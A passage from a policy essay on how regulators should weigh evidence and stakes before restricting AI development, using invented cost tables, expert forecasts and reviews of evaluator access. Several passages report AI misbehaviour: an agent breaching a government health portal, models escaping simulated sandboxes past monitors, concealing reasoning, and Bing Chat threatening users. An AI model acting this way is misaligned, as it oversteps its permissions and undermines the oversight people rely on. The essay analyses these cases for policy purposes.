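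The loss from a mistake has to include whatever the correct decision would have gained. Page's $700 million includes that gain, but a 10 to 1 ratio may not. *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (Jellema, 2025) discusses an example in which a false conviction scores −10, a false acquittal −1, a correct conviction +1 and a correct acquittal 0. Acquitting a guilty person then loses 2 points rather than 1, because the state also loses the benefit of convicting them, and the standard of proof falls from 91% to 83%. With other reasonable scores for correct verdicts, the standard can be anywhere from 55% to 95%. *Re-thinking the criminal standard of proof* (Laudan and Saunders, 2009) reports that scholars still disagree about the values and even about the equations. Tribe (1971), in *Trial by Mathematics*, thought the usefulness of such methods in court had been greatly exaggerated.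 These are good reasons not to let a formula decide a case, but they matter less when the aim is to compare rules on the same assumptions.

### The evidence rule as a special case

If the costs of the two mistakes never change, a regulator that weighs the stakes will act at the same probability every time. An evidence rule is therefore a stakes rule with the stakes held fixed. *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules* (Kaplow, 2013) notes that a fixed standard is optimal if it matches the ratio of the costs, but that this ratio "tends to vary substantially across situations". A regulator might rightly refuse a licence for a nuclear power plant because of a small probability of disaster. *Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) compares an ordinary driving licence with a licence to carry hazardous substances. Both require a driving test, but an examiner should be much surer that the second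 driver is safe.

Kaplan accepted that the standard should vary. The teaching notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13* (2012) quote him as writing that the necessary probability of guilt will vary with the crime "and indeed with the particular defendant". Criminal courts reject this, and Ligertwood gives an example that helps explain why. After a spate of burglaries, a jury might reason that acquitting the culprit would be very harmful, while a wrong conviction would do little harm to an unemployed man with a criminal record and no family. It could then convict him on slight evidence. An AI regulator that followed the formula would likewise halt a small developer on weaker evidence than a large one, because the halt would do less harm. A legislature should know that the stakes rule has this consequence, which some people will find sensible and others unjust.

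Australian civil courts take some account of the stakes when deciding whether evidence is sufficient. In *Briginshaw v. Briginshaw* (1938), a divorce case about adultery, Justice Dixon held that how satisfied a court must be depends partly on "the gravity of the consequences flowing from a particular finding". In *In re B*, the House of Lords refused to vary the English standard this way.

### An invented ladder

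Suppose a regulator can choose among three measures, each of which averts a fixed share of the expected harm. The figures are invented.

| Rung | Cost | Share of expected harm averted | Probability at which it beats doing nothing, if the harm is $100 billion | The same, if the harm is $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | $10 million | 10% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Waiting period | $2 billion | 30% | 6.7% | 0.067% |
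| Halt in training | $50 billion | 60% | 83% | 0.83% |

Each rung's threshold is its cost divided by the harm it would avert if the danger were real. A halt would cost $50 billion and avert $60 billion of a $100 billion harm, so its threshold is 83%. Kaplan's formula gives the same figure.

More than one measure can be better than doing nothing, so the regulator should also compare each measure with the next milder one. Moving from an audit to a waiting period costs an extra $1.99 billion and averts another 20% of the expected harm. That is worth doing if the probability of the danger is above about 10% for a harm of $100 billion, or above about 0.1% for a harm of $10 trillion. Moving from a waiting period to a halt costs an extra $48 billion and averts another 30%. For a harm of $100 billion, that isn't worth doing even if the danger is certain, because it averts only another $30 billion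 of harm. For a harm of $10 trillion, it is worth doing if the probability is above 1.6%.

In this example, the evidence rule's standards are 30% for an audit, 50% for a waiting period and 75% for a halt. The 30% and 75% figures are the averages that judges in McCauliff's survey gave for reasonable suspicion and for clear and convincing evidence. The regulator is assumed to use the harshest measure its evidence allows under this rule, and the measure with the largest net benefit under the stakes rule.

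| Probability of the harm | Stakes rule, harm of $100 billion | Stakes rule, harm of $10 trillion | Evidence rule, any harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | Nothing | Audit | Nothing |
| 1% | Audit | Waiting period | Nothing |
| 5% | Audit | Halt | Nothing |
| 20% | Waiting period | Halt | Nothing |
| 40% | Waiting period | Halt | Audit |
| 60% | Waiting period | Halt | Waiting period |
| 80% | Waiting period | Halt | Halt |

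For a $100 billion harm, the rules agree between 50% and 75%, where both impose the waiting period, and below 0.1%, where neither imposes anything. For a $10 trillion harm, they agree only above 75% or below 0.001%. In general, they agree when the evidence is so strong or so weak that the threshold doesn't matter, or when the harm is close to the size the legislature had in mind when it set the standards.

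Each of the invented standards is right for a different size of harm. If the alternative is to do nothing, a 30% standard for the audit is right for a harm of about $330 million, a 50% standard for the waiting period for about $13 billion, and a 75% standard for the halt for about $111 billion. A legislature that copied its percentages from the courts would be assuming harms of these sizes without knowing it.

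Two cases show how expensive the disagreements can be. In the first, a 2% chance of a $10 trillion harm gives an expected harm of $200 billion. A halt costs $50 billion and averts $120 billion of that harm, for a net benefit of $70 billion, compared with $58 billion for the waiting period and about $20 billion for the audit. The stakes rule requires a halt, while the evidence rule requires no action and so forgoes the $70 billion.

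In the second case, there is a 60% chance of a $1 billion harm. The evidence rule imposes the waiting period, which costs $2 billion and averts $180 million. The stakes rule requires only the audit, which costs $10 million and averts $60 million. A defender of the evidence rule could fairly reply that good evidence permits a waiting period without requiring one, and that a sensible official would stop at the audit. But the official would have to weigh the stakes to make that choice, and this version of the rule still wouldn't permit even an audit in the first case, where the evidence is too weak.

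### When the probability is itself uncertain

Suppose ten equally credible experts estimate the chance of a $10 trillion harm. Nine say 0.05% and the tenth says 20%. The average is about 2%, so under the stakes rule the regulator halts training. Without the tenth expert's estimate, the average would be 0.05% and the regulator would order only an audit, which is two rungs lower.

Averaging is still the correct way to minimise expected cost, as Page explains. A court might prefer to ask whether the probability is more likely than not to exceed the threshold. Nine of the ten experts put the probability below 1.6%, the threshold for moving from a waiting period to a halt, so the regulator would not halt under this test. Page shows that the test is too lax for small chances of very large harms, because an estimate near zero can be too low by much more than it can be too high. The tenth expert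 might be right, and ignoring that possibility has a higher expected cost than a halt.

Someone who distrusts the tenth expert may want a second standard for how confident the state must be in the probability itself. Jellema describes a proposal for preventive detention under which a court must be 90% confident that the risk of reoffending is at least 50%. With one existing method of assessing offenders, the predicted risk would have to reach 65% to meet that standard. The benzene decision used a similar two-part standard, requiring OSHA to show that a significant risk was more likely than not. Under such a standard, the state tolerates more risk whenever its knowledge is poor. A danger can be larger than the best estimate as easily as it can be smaller, so a rule that always resolves uncertainty in the developer's favour is not neutral.

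### An alarm that is usually false

So far the probabilities have been assumed. Regulators will usually start with some idea of how common a danger is and revise it after a test. Suppose that 1% of new models have a fault that would cause $10 trillion in harm. A test flags 90% of the faulty models and 10% of the safe ones.

Among 1,000 models, 10 are faulty and 9 of them set off the alarm. Of the 990 safe models, 99 set it off too. Only 9 of the 108 alarms are genuine, so a model that sets off the alarm has a 1 in 12 (8.3%) chance of being faulty. Kaplow's version of Bayes' rule gives the same result by multiplying the odds before the test by the strength of the evidence. A faulty model is nine times as likely as a safe one to set off the alarm, so odds of 1 to 99 become 9 to 99, or 1 to 11.

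Under the stakes rule, the regulator halts training after every alarm. The expected harm is now $833 billion, and a halt brings a net benefit of $450 billion, compared with $248 billion for a waiting period. On these figures, halting is still right even though the regulator stops eleven safe models for each faulty one, and the developers of those eleven lose $550 billion between them.

The regulator imposes the waiting period even after a clean test. One faulty model and 891 safe ones pass, so a model that passes has a 0.11% chance of being faulty. That is slightly above the 0.1% at which a waiting period becomes better than an audit. Every model therefore has to wait, and the test result affects only whether the developer must also stop training. The trigger was meant to work case by case, but it has become a standing rule for the waiting period. Kaplow gives a medical example of the same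 effect. A patient has a one in five chance of a fatal condition and the test results are completely uninformative, but treatment is still plainly right because its drawbacks are so small compared with its possible benefit.

A standing rule that makes every new model wait may be sensible if each one carries a small chance of an enormous harm, and a legislature could simply enact such a rule openly. But the regulator cannot claim that the waiting period responds to evidence about a particular developer. The outcome is also sensitive to the test's accuracy and the estimated harm. If a test caught 92% of faulty models, the risk after a clean result would fall to 0.09%, and models that passed would not have to wait. But if someone then raised the estimated harm from $10 trillion to $12 trillion, they would have to wait again. The larger the feared harm, the more accurate a test must be before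 passing it can exempt a model from the wait.

The evidence rule has the opposite weakness. An alarm raises the probability to only 8.3%, and the regulator cannot order an audit below 30%. A second alarm from an independent test would raise it to 45%, enough for an audit, and a third to 88%, enough for a halt. But if the regulator needs an audit to get the second and third results, it will never get them. The mistake is the 30% standard for an audit, and a much lower one would put little burden on developers.

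### The price of an evidence floor

Suppose a combined rule forbids a halt below a 20% probability and a waiting period below 5%, with no floor for an audit. An alarm puts the probability at 8.3%, so the regulator may impose the waiting period but not the halt. The floor on halts reduces the expected net benefit by about $202 billion, from $450 billion to $248 billion. A clean test puts the probability at 0.11%, so the regulator may order only an audit. This loses about $250 million compared with the waiting period, but a clean test can again release a model.

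The floor for the waiting period restores a case-by-case decision at a cost of $250 million for each model that passes. The floor for a halt costs about 800 times as much each time an alarm sounds, so it needs a much better justification.

One possible justification is that the regulator's figures are wrong. The table shows how far each figure would have to change, with the others held fixed, before a halt after an alarm stopped being better than a waiting period.

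| Assumption | Regulator's figure | A waiting period is better if the true figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the harm | $10 trillion | Below $1.9 trillion |
| Share of new models with the fault | 1% | Below 0.18% |
| Cost of a halt | $50 billion | Above $252 billion |
| Share of expected harm that a halt averts | 60% | Below 36% |

The regulator would have to be wrong about any of the first three assumptions by a factor of about five. Mistakes of that size are quite possible for dangers nobody has observed, because the real probability estimates are so weak. The last assumption is more vulnerable. If rivals carry on training, a halt by one developer could easily avert 36% of the danger instead of 60%. Several smaller mistakes together can have the same effect. If the harm is really $5 trillion, 0.5% of models are faulty and a halt averts 50% of the danger, the waiting period is the better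 choice.

However, the floor does more harm when officials underestimate the danger, and a legislature cannot assume that all mistakes favour intervention. The floor is worth having only if officials are much more likely to exaggerate the danger than to underestimate it.

They might do so deliberately. If an official or a rival company fabricates an alarm about a safe model, the floor saves $48 billion by limiting the regulator to a waiting period. If the alarm is honest, the floor loses an expected $202 billion. The floor saves more than it loses if, without it, the regulator would act on more than four fabricated alarms for every honest one. Such a system would be extremely corrupt, but the floor could be worthwhile at a lower ratio if abuse also does less direct damage, such as leading companies to spend heavily on influencing the regulator.

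The regulator does better if it can gather more evidence while it waits. Suppose a second, independent test is available during the waiting period and costs almost nothing. One time in six it will raise another alarm, which brings the probability to 45%, above the floor, and the regulator can then order the halt. If a later halt still averts 60% of the harm, waiting for the second test has a net benefit of about $465 billion, about $15 billion more than halting immediately, because most of the safe developers never have to stop. A careful regulator under the stakes rule would also wait for the test, so the floor would cause no loss in this case.

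This depends on timing. Halting at once would be better if the delay reduced the share of harm that a halt averts from 60% to less than about 58%. At 50%, the floor would cost about $60 billion, still far less than $202 billion. The second test must also be independent of the first, which is hard to establish for AI.

### Whether to trust the person doing the weighing

All of these calculations take as given how bad each kind of mistake is, but people disagree widely about that. Jellema reports a survey about physical restraints in psychiatric hospitals. The typical former patient considered one unnecessary use of restraints as bad as 141 failures to use them when needed. The typical psychiatrist considered one such failure as bad as seven unnecessary uses. Under Kaplan's formula, staff applying the patients' values would need to be 99% certain that a restraint was needed before using it,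 while staff applying the psychiatrists' values would need to be only 12.5% certain. AI developers and safety officials may well differ as much.

To choose between a fixed and a variable standard, the legal scholar Erik Lillquist suggested asking whether the right standard varies widely from case to case and whether decision-makers are likely to get it badly wrong. Jellema applies these questions to preventive detention. A variable standard is better if only the first answer is yes, and a fixed one is better if only the second is. For AI, both answers are probably yes. In the invented example, the right threshold for a halt fell from 83% to 0.83% when the harm grew a hundredfold. Officials also have little experience from which to judge that harm. Lillquist's questions do not settle such cases, and a combined rule is most attractive there.

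Economic theory gives this some support. *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2016) studies a principal who must delegate decisions to a better-informed agent who tends to go too far, as when a company delegates budgeting to managers who want more money than they need. If checking the agent's information is cheap enough, the best arrangement lets the agent choose freely up to a limit and exceed it only after a check. Checking every decision is never best, however cheap the checks are. For a legislature delegating to an overcautious AI regulator, this result favours leaving audits to the regulator's judgment and requiring evidence for a halt.

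The model assumes that a check reveals the truth. But checking an AI system again may leave the regulator nearly as uncertain as before, in which case an evidence floor blocks justified halts along with unjustified ones. The model also assumes an agent who wants to intervene too much. A regulator that is too close to the industry will want to intervene too little, and an evidence floor would give it an excuse not to act. The legislature would instead need to set a level of expected harm at which that regulator must act.

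## What evidence a government can have, and when it arrives

The regulator in the invented example knew how common the danger was, how much harm it would do and how accurate the test was. A real regulator would know much less. The stakes rule works only if somebody can estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and the evidence rule works only if proof arrives before the catastrophe. Both assumptions are doubtful for automated AI research. Most of the relevant evidence also belongs to the companies a government might want to restrict.

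### Whether anyone can estimate the probability

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on anyone's estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. A forecaster can justify an estimate by counting similar events, as a car insurer does with accidents, or by using a reliable theory. Nothing like extinction by AI has ever happened, so there are no similar events to count. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them, but nobody has a comparable theory of how companies, governments and future machines will behave. Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers" because forecasters have only personal judgment to rely on.

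Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a forecaster's record on other questions shows how well they estimate the risk of very rare events. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. The second overstates a one-in-a-million danger ten thousandfold. But the two disagree only about events with a probability below 1%, so luck on the other questions hides the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, with a common scoring method, each forecaster would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before the better one was 95% likely to be ahead. This assumes that the two answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, roughly a hundred thousand would be enough, which is still far more than anyone is likely to set.

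Their main example is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. AI experts and "superforecasters", people trained in forecasting methods that work well in fields such as geopolitics, spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The table lists their estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and what each rule would require if a regulator assigned the same probability to the $10 trillion harm in the invented example. The forecasts concern a much larger harm over a much longer period, so only the size of the disagreement applies to the example.

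| Who gave the estimate | Estimate | Stakes rule | Combined rule | Evidence rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 75th percentile | 12% | Halt | Waiting period | Nothing |
| AI experts, median | 3% | Halt | Audit | Nothing |
| Superforecasters, 75th percentile | 1% | Waiting period | Audit | Nothing |
| Superforecasters, median | 0.38% | Waiting period | Audit | Nothing |
| AI experts, 25th percentile | 0.25% | Waiting period | Audit | Nothing |
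| Superforecasters, 25th percentile | Close to zero | Audit or nothing | Audit or nothing | Nothing |

Under the stakes rule, the choice of advisers could decide whether a company has to stop training. Under the evidence rule, the regulator does nothing, because every estimate is below the rule's lowest standard. That makes the rule predictable, but the regulator does nothing even if the more worried experts are correct. The evidence floors in the combined rule narrow the range of outcomes, and most of the estimates lead to an audit.

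These forecasts are four years old and predate the systems that now worry governments, but the evidence has improved less than one might expect. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) still finds little empirical evidence about catastrophic risks from AI. He accepts that experts' guesses may be the best evidence available, but recommends that policymakers also use ways of describing uncertainty that don't require a probability. With dozens of cases of misbehaving agents recorded in 2026, forecasters can begin to estimate how often agents break out of test environments, but using that rate to estimate the chance of extinction is still guesswork. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend in deaths caused by AI so far would probably imply a very low chance of extinction, but would describe present technology and not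 the future systems that people fear.

### What a regulator can do with a bad estimate

A reader commenting beneath Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raises the strong objection that uncertainty also counts against their own position. They reject restrictions on AI development and expect such policies to increase the risk of extinction, which is itself a forecast about a subject they consider too uncertain to forecast. In a footnote, they respond to the related point that forecasters may underestimate the danger. They argue that people who want to restrict others' freedom are relying on high estimates and so must justify them. Supporters of the stakes rule would instead put the burden of proof on the developers.

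A poor estimate can also be good enough for some decisions. In the invented example, an audit was worth ordering if the probability of the $10 trillion harm was above 0.001%. Both groups' median estimates in the tournament were far higher, so a regulator could order the audit without deciding which group to believe. Moving from a waiting period to a halt required a probability of 1.6%, which is between the superforecasters' median and the AI experts'. The unreliability of the estimates therefore matters most for the harshest measures. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They think forecasts need less justification when the policy is milder, and they favour policies that would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

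Another comment on the essay points out that a regulator needs to know how much a measure would reduce the danger, and better forecasts of the overall probability of extinction wouldn't provide that. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, a forecaster might put the chance of a collision very low because people would probably try to deflect it, but someone would still need to deflect it. Similarly, some forecasters may give AI a low probability of causing extinction because they expect governments to intervene. A government that took the low figure as a reason not to intervene would be misreading it.

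Narayanan and Kapoor see more value in forecasts of milestones, such as test results or economic effects, because these events happen often enough for people to check who was right. A legislature could write a restriction that takes effect when a measurable milestone is reached. For automated AI research, the obvious measure is how much AI has sped up the research, but the companies hold nearly all the data.

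### Who holds the evidence

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a high standard of evidence makes governments systematically neglect certain risks. Researchers produce less evidence about harms that are hard to measure or have no precedent, and companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a search assistant that sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the problem but never published an account of the technical and management decisions behind it, so other developers could not learn from them.

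A long period without accidents can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before breaking apart on its tenth, and Casper and colleagues think those successes contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings. A regulator who counted only observed harm would have rated the shuttle safe before the tenth launch.

Their historical cases concern industries that used uncertainty to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer wrote that the science of global warming was too uncertain "to justify drastic action at this time". Casper and colleagues print these two remarks beside one from a 2024 letter by members of Congress opposing California's AI bill. They blank out the subjects and invite readers to guess which is which. They also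 quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay".

The tobacco case supports the argument less than it appears to. The US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, so an evidence rule applied honestly would have allowed Congress to act by 1965. The industry and its allies were refusing to accept good evidence, which people can do under any rule. Evidence about runaway automated research, by contrast, is thin. Climate change is a closer match, because scientists predicted the damage before anyone could detect it, and their prediction led people to look for it.

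Their more damaging argument is about incentives. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because the other side in a lawsuit may obtain the documents. Casper and colleagues cite *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), which a company lost partly because of its internal communications about a risk. An AI developer under an evidence rule has the same reason not to run tests that might reveal dangers. They also criticize some advocates of evidence-based policy. Five of the 17 signatories of the 2024 statement discussed earlier had industry affiliations that it didn't disclose, among them a vice president at Meta and co-founders of AI companies. The statement later included a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. These ties don't make the statement wrong, but readers should have known about them.

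### A low bar for finding out

Casper and colleagues still want governments to use evidence. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts regulates process. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because these rules produce the missing understanding.

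They list 15 such measures. Developers would register their most advanced systems with the government, document how much computing power they use, assess risks themselves and through outsiders, and report serious incidents. The law would protect whistleblowers. Courts could compare a defendant's safety documents with those of its competitors, which would put a developer with unusually thin records at a disadvantage. The public would get redacted versions of the documents that the authorities receive in full.

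Defenders of the evidence rule can accept nearly all of this. Their best reply to Casper and colleagues is that a government can require very little evidence for measures that gather information and still require strong evidence for a halt. If every large developer must submit to audits, whether or not it is under suspicion, the regulator can collect the evidence it needs for harsher measures, and a developer gains much less by not looking for that evidence itself.

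Developers may object that this compromise burdens them with documentation, but the largest of them have publicly committed to many of the same practices. They may also fear that their disclosures will lead to tougher rules. Casper and colleagues reply that if so, the information will have persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. That reply is sound, but it doesn't address trade secrets. An examiner's findings about how an AI company speeds up its research could be the company's most valuable secrets.

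With a low bar for audits, the regulator can learn more, but it may still not learn enough to meet a high standard for a halt, or may learn it too late.

### Measuring the speed of AI research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* explains why the usual data aren't enough to determine how far AI has automated AI research. Most tests of AI systems cover software engineering and leave out other parts of the work, such as choosing which ideas to pursue. Systems that do well on tests may also fail to speed up research inside a company. The paper proposes 14 measures to interpret together, including how researchers spend their time, how computing power is divided between uses, and how often AI systems subvert the people overseeing them. For example, if a company were using AI for more of its high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in AI-generated work, that would be a serious warning.

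The available figures measure different things. Anthropic reported that its engineers each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used standard economic models to estimate what the figure implies for research as a whole. Every model he tried implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output, if each line of code is as good as it used to be (Kwa, 2026). Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

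Anthropic's own public estimate was lower. Its August risk report said that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). Anthropic had become less confident in this estimate because its models scored so well on its most concrete tests that the tests could no longer measure improvement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version was less reassuring, with a central estimate just under two and the statement that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

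The most thorough outside measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR's staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results. METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of an index of AI capabilities, comparing the year since October 2025 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025.

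| Estimate | Result |
|---|---|
| Growth of the index, relative to the earlier period | 1.9 times as fast |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range when METR varied its method of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Result when METR included models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | Perhaps 80%, very uncertain |

METR suggests that the lower figure of 1.4 may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less finely tuned to such tests than other companies' models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how far the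 result applies to messier work.

Suppose a statute imposed a waiting period once a developer's progress had doubled, and the regulator had to show this on the balance of probabilities. With a central estimate of 1.9, the regulator would have a roughly even chance of succeeding. The outcome could easily depend on whether it included other companies' models, a technical choice that a court would struggle to review. A threshold of 1.3 would be much easier to prove from the same data, but it would be further from the danger the legislature had in mind. None of these figures shows whether progress will keep accelerating, which depends on the returns to research effort.

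Under the stakes rule, a regulator can use the estimate without waiting for a more precise one. If the regulator learns that AI probably accounts for most of a large acceleration, it could reasonably raise the probability it assigns to runaway progress. But it would have no established way to decide by how much, so two careful officials could read METR's assessment and reach very different figures.

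### Evidence that arrives late

AI developers, their evaluators and the public learn about events at different times. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister considered the direct effects minor, but a government that learns of a serious breach three months later cannot impose a useful emergency measure.

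Outside assessments take time even when the company cooperates. METR published its investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face on 26 August, four to eight weeks after the event. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models that Anthropic had on 15 July, and appeared on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. By the time the public could read this, Anthropic had had 16 weeks to use the models. That is nearly long enough for the length of task its models can complete to double, at the rate of improvement Anthropic reported in June.

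These delays are long compared with the proposed waiting periods. Anthropic's 14-day wait would have ended before outsiders published any of these findings. A 90-day wait would have covered the Hugging Face investigation but not the review of the July models. If a waiting period is meant to let outsiders examine a new model, the legislature should either base the period's length on how long an examination takes or have the examiners start before training ends.

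METR's earlier review shows how evidence can support a reassuring conclusion only for a while. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered whether Anthropic's models might pursue harmful aims of their own. Their best guess in October was that the risk of catastrophe had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested.

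The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so it can't establish that the safeguards would fail. But it does show why a regulator shouldn't treat a finding of low risk as lasting. If a model is safe because it is too weak to do much damage, the finding is little evidence that a stronger successor will be safe. In May, METR (2026) had similarly judged that Anthropic's February report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

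Waiting may also make some evidence worse. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of bad intentions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when testers ask them to. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers run them, recent models got past a monitor that could see only their actions more often than older ones did. The institute thinks other monitoring methods cannot yet fully replace reading visible reasoning.

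A regulator may collect more incident reports each month while losing the ability to tell what the newest models are doing. This is a serious problem for the evidence rule, whose supporters usually assume that a regulator who waits will know more. Poorer monitoring also makes the probabilities used in the stakes rule less reliable, although that rule at least allows the regulator to act on them.

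A legislature could make poor monitoring itself grounds for restrictions. A regulator can test whether a developer's monitors catch a model when it misbehaves, even if it can't prove that the model is likely to cause a catastrophe. If the monitors miss, say, a third of planted violations, the regulator can prove that to an ordinary civil standard, and a court can review the finding. That could justify keeping the model out of AI research until the monitoring improves.

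### Evaluators inside the companies

The most promising way to shorten the delays is to place outside evaluators inside the companies. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff the access it had promised. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Under earlier, stricter terms, it could have blocked the October review entirely, though it removed nothing from it. OpenAI followed in November with agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

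In its assessment of Anthropic's research speed, METR was able to publish its overall conclusions but disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers go faster. This is a fair concern, since publishing how one company doubled its pace might well speed up the rest. The redactions also mean that readers must take METR's interpretation on trust, even though METR thought much of the hidden evidence was open to several readings. Redactions mattered much less to the conclusions of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Evidence about the speed of research may be more sensitive than evidence about safety.

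*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to provide real oversight, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has granted. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside. However, METR takes no payment from the companies, although they give it free use of their models, and it has published several unwelcome findings about Anthropic. This record counts against the charge that it is too friendly. The complaint about authority is harder to answer, because METR's access depends on Anthropic's continuing consent, whereas a bank examiner has legal powers that the bank cannot cancel.

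Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, thinks people expect evaluators to verify companies' claims too early. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute, and that there is no settled method for measuring the risk. She thinks evaluators should instead investigate open questions as scientists do and publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Other companies could then copy safety methods that work, and outside scientists could judge whether the evaluators did a good job.

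A government, unlike METR, can require companies to show it the evidence that they withhold from the public. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends confidential reporting to governments for some of the most sensitive measures, including how companies divide their computing power and incidents in which AI systems subvert oversight. A law requiring an embedded evaluator to send the regulator an unredacted report would remove much of the delay without giving secrets to competitors. The regulator could use that report to justify a waiting period, and a judge could examine it in private if the developer appealed. Outside scientists would still be unable to check the report, so the regulator would need enough technical staff to notice when an evaluator had misread the data.

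## Whether a stakes-based rule permits unlimited intervention

When outsiders can't see a regulator's evidence, they can't easily tell whether the regulator has exaggerated a danger. Exaggeration is especially useful to a regulator under the stakes rule, because a larger danger justifies a harsher measure. Critics therefore argue that the rule places no real limit on the state.

### The objection

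Under the stakes rule, the probability needed to justify a measure falls as the feared harm grows. The halt in the invented example required a probability of 83% for a harm of $100 billion and 0.83% for one of $10 trillion. For a harm of $1 quadrillion, it would require 0.0083%. The threshold approaches zero, so any probability above zero would justify a halt if the harm were large enough.

Under a stakes-based rule, a large enough harm can justify intervention even if it is unlikely. This becomes a political problem because somebody has to estimate the size of the harm, and nobody can check an estimate of a disaster that has never happened. An official who can't show that a danger is likely can describe a worse one instead, so whoever describes the harm controls the power to intervene. To show that the rule doesn't permit unlimited intervention, its defenders have to show that something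 limits the estimate of the harm, that the downsides of intervening grow along with the estimate, or that a separate safeguard stops the regulator.

Some writers count human extinction as an astronomically large harm because they include everyone who might otherwise have lived. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested at least 10 quadrillion future lives on Earth alone, so cutting the risk of extinction by one in a trillion would save 10,000 lives on average. If the harm is infinite, the rule gives no useful answer, because any chance of extinction would justify a halt, and a halt might also have a tiny chance of causing extinction, for example by letting a less careful country build the technology first. A legislature could tell its regulator to count only people now alive. At $10 million a life, roughly what American agencies use, the harm counted would be at most about $80 quadrillion,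 and the threshold for the hypothetical halt would still be only about one in a million.

### *Dennis* and *Brandenburg*

American courts once used something close to the stakes rule to decide when the government could punish political speech. In 1948 federal prosecutors charged the leaders of the Communist Party under the Smith Act, which made it a crime to advocate overthrowing the government by force. The prosecutors accused them of conspiring to organise a party that would teach and advocate a revolution, not of attempting one. Much of the evidence came from books by Marx, Lenin and Stalin. A jury convicted eleven men, and the judge sentenced ten to five years in prison and one to three.

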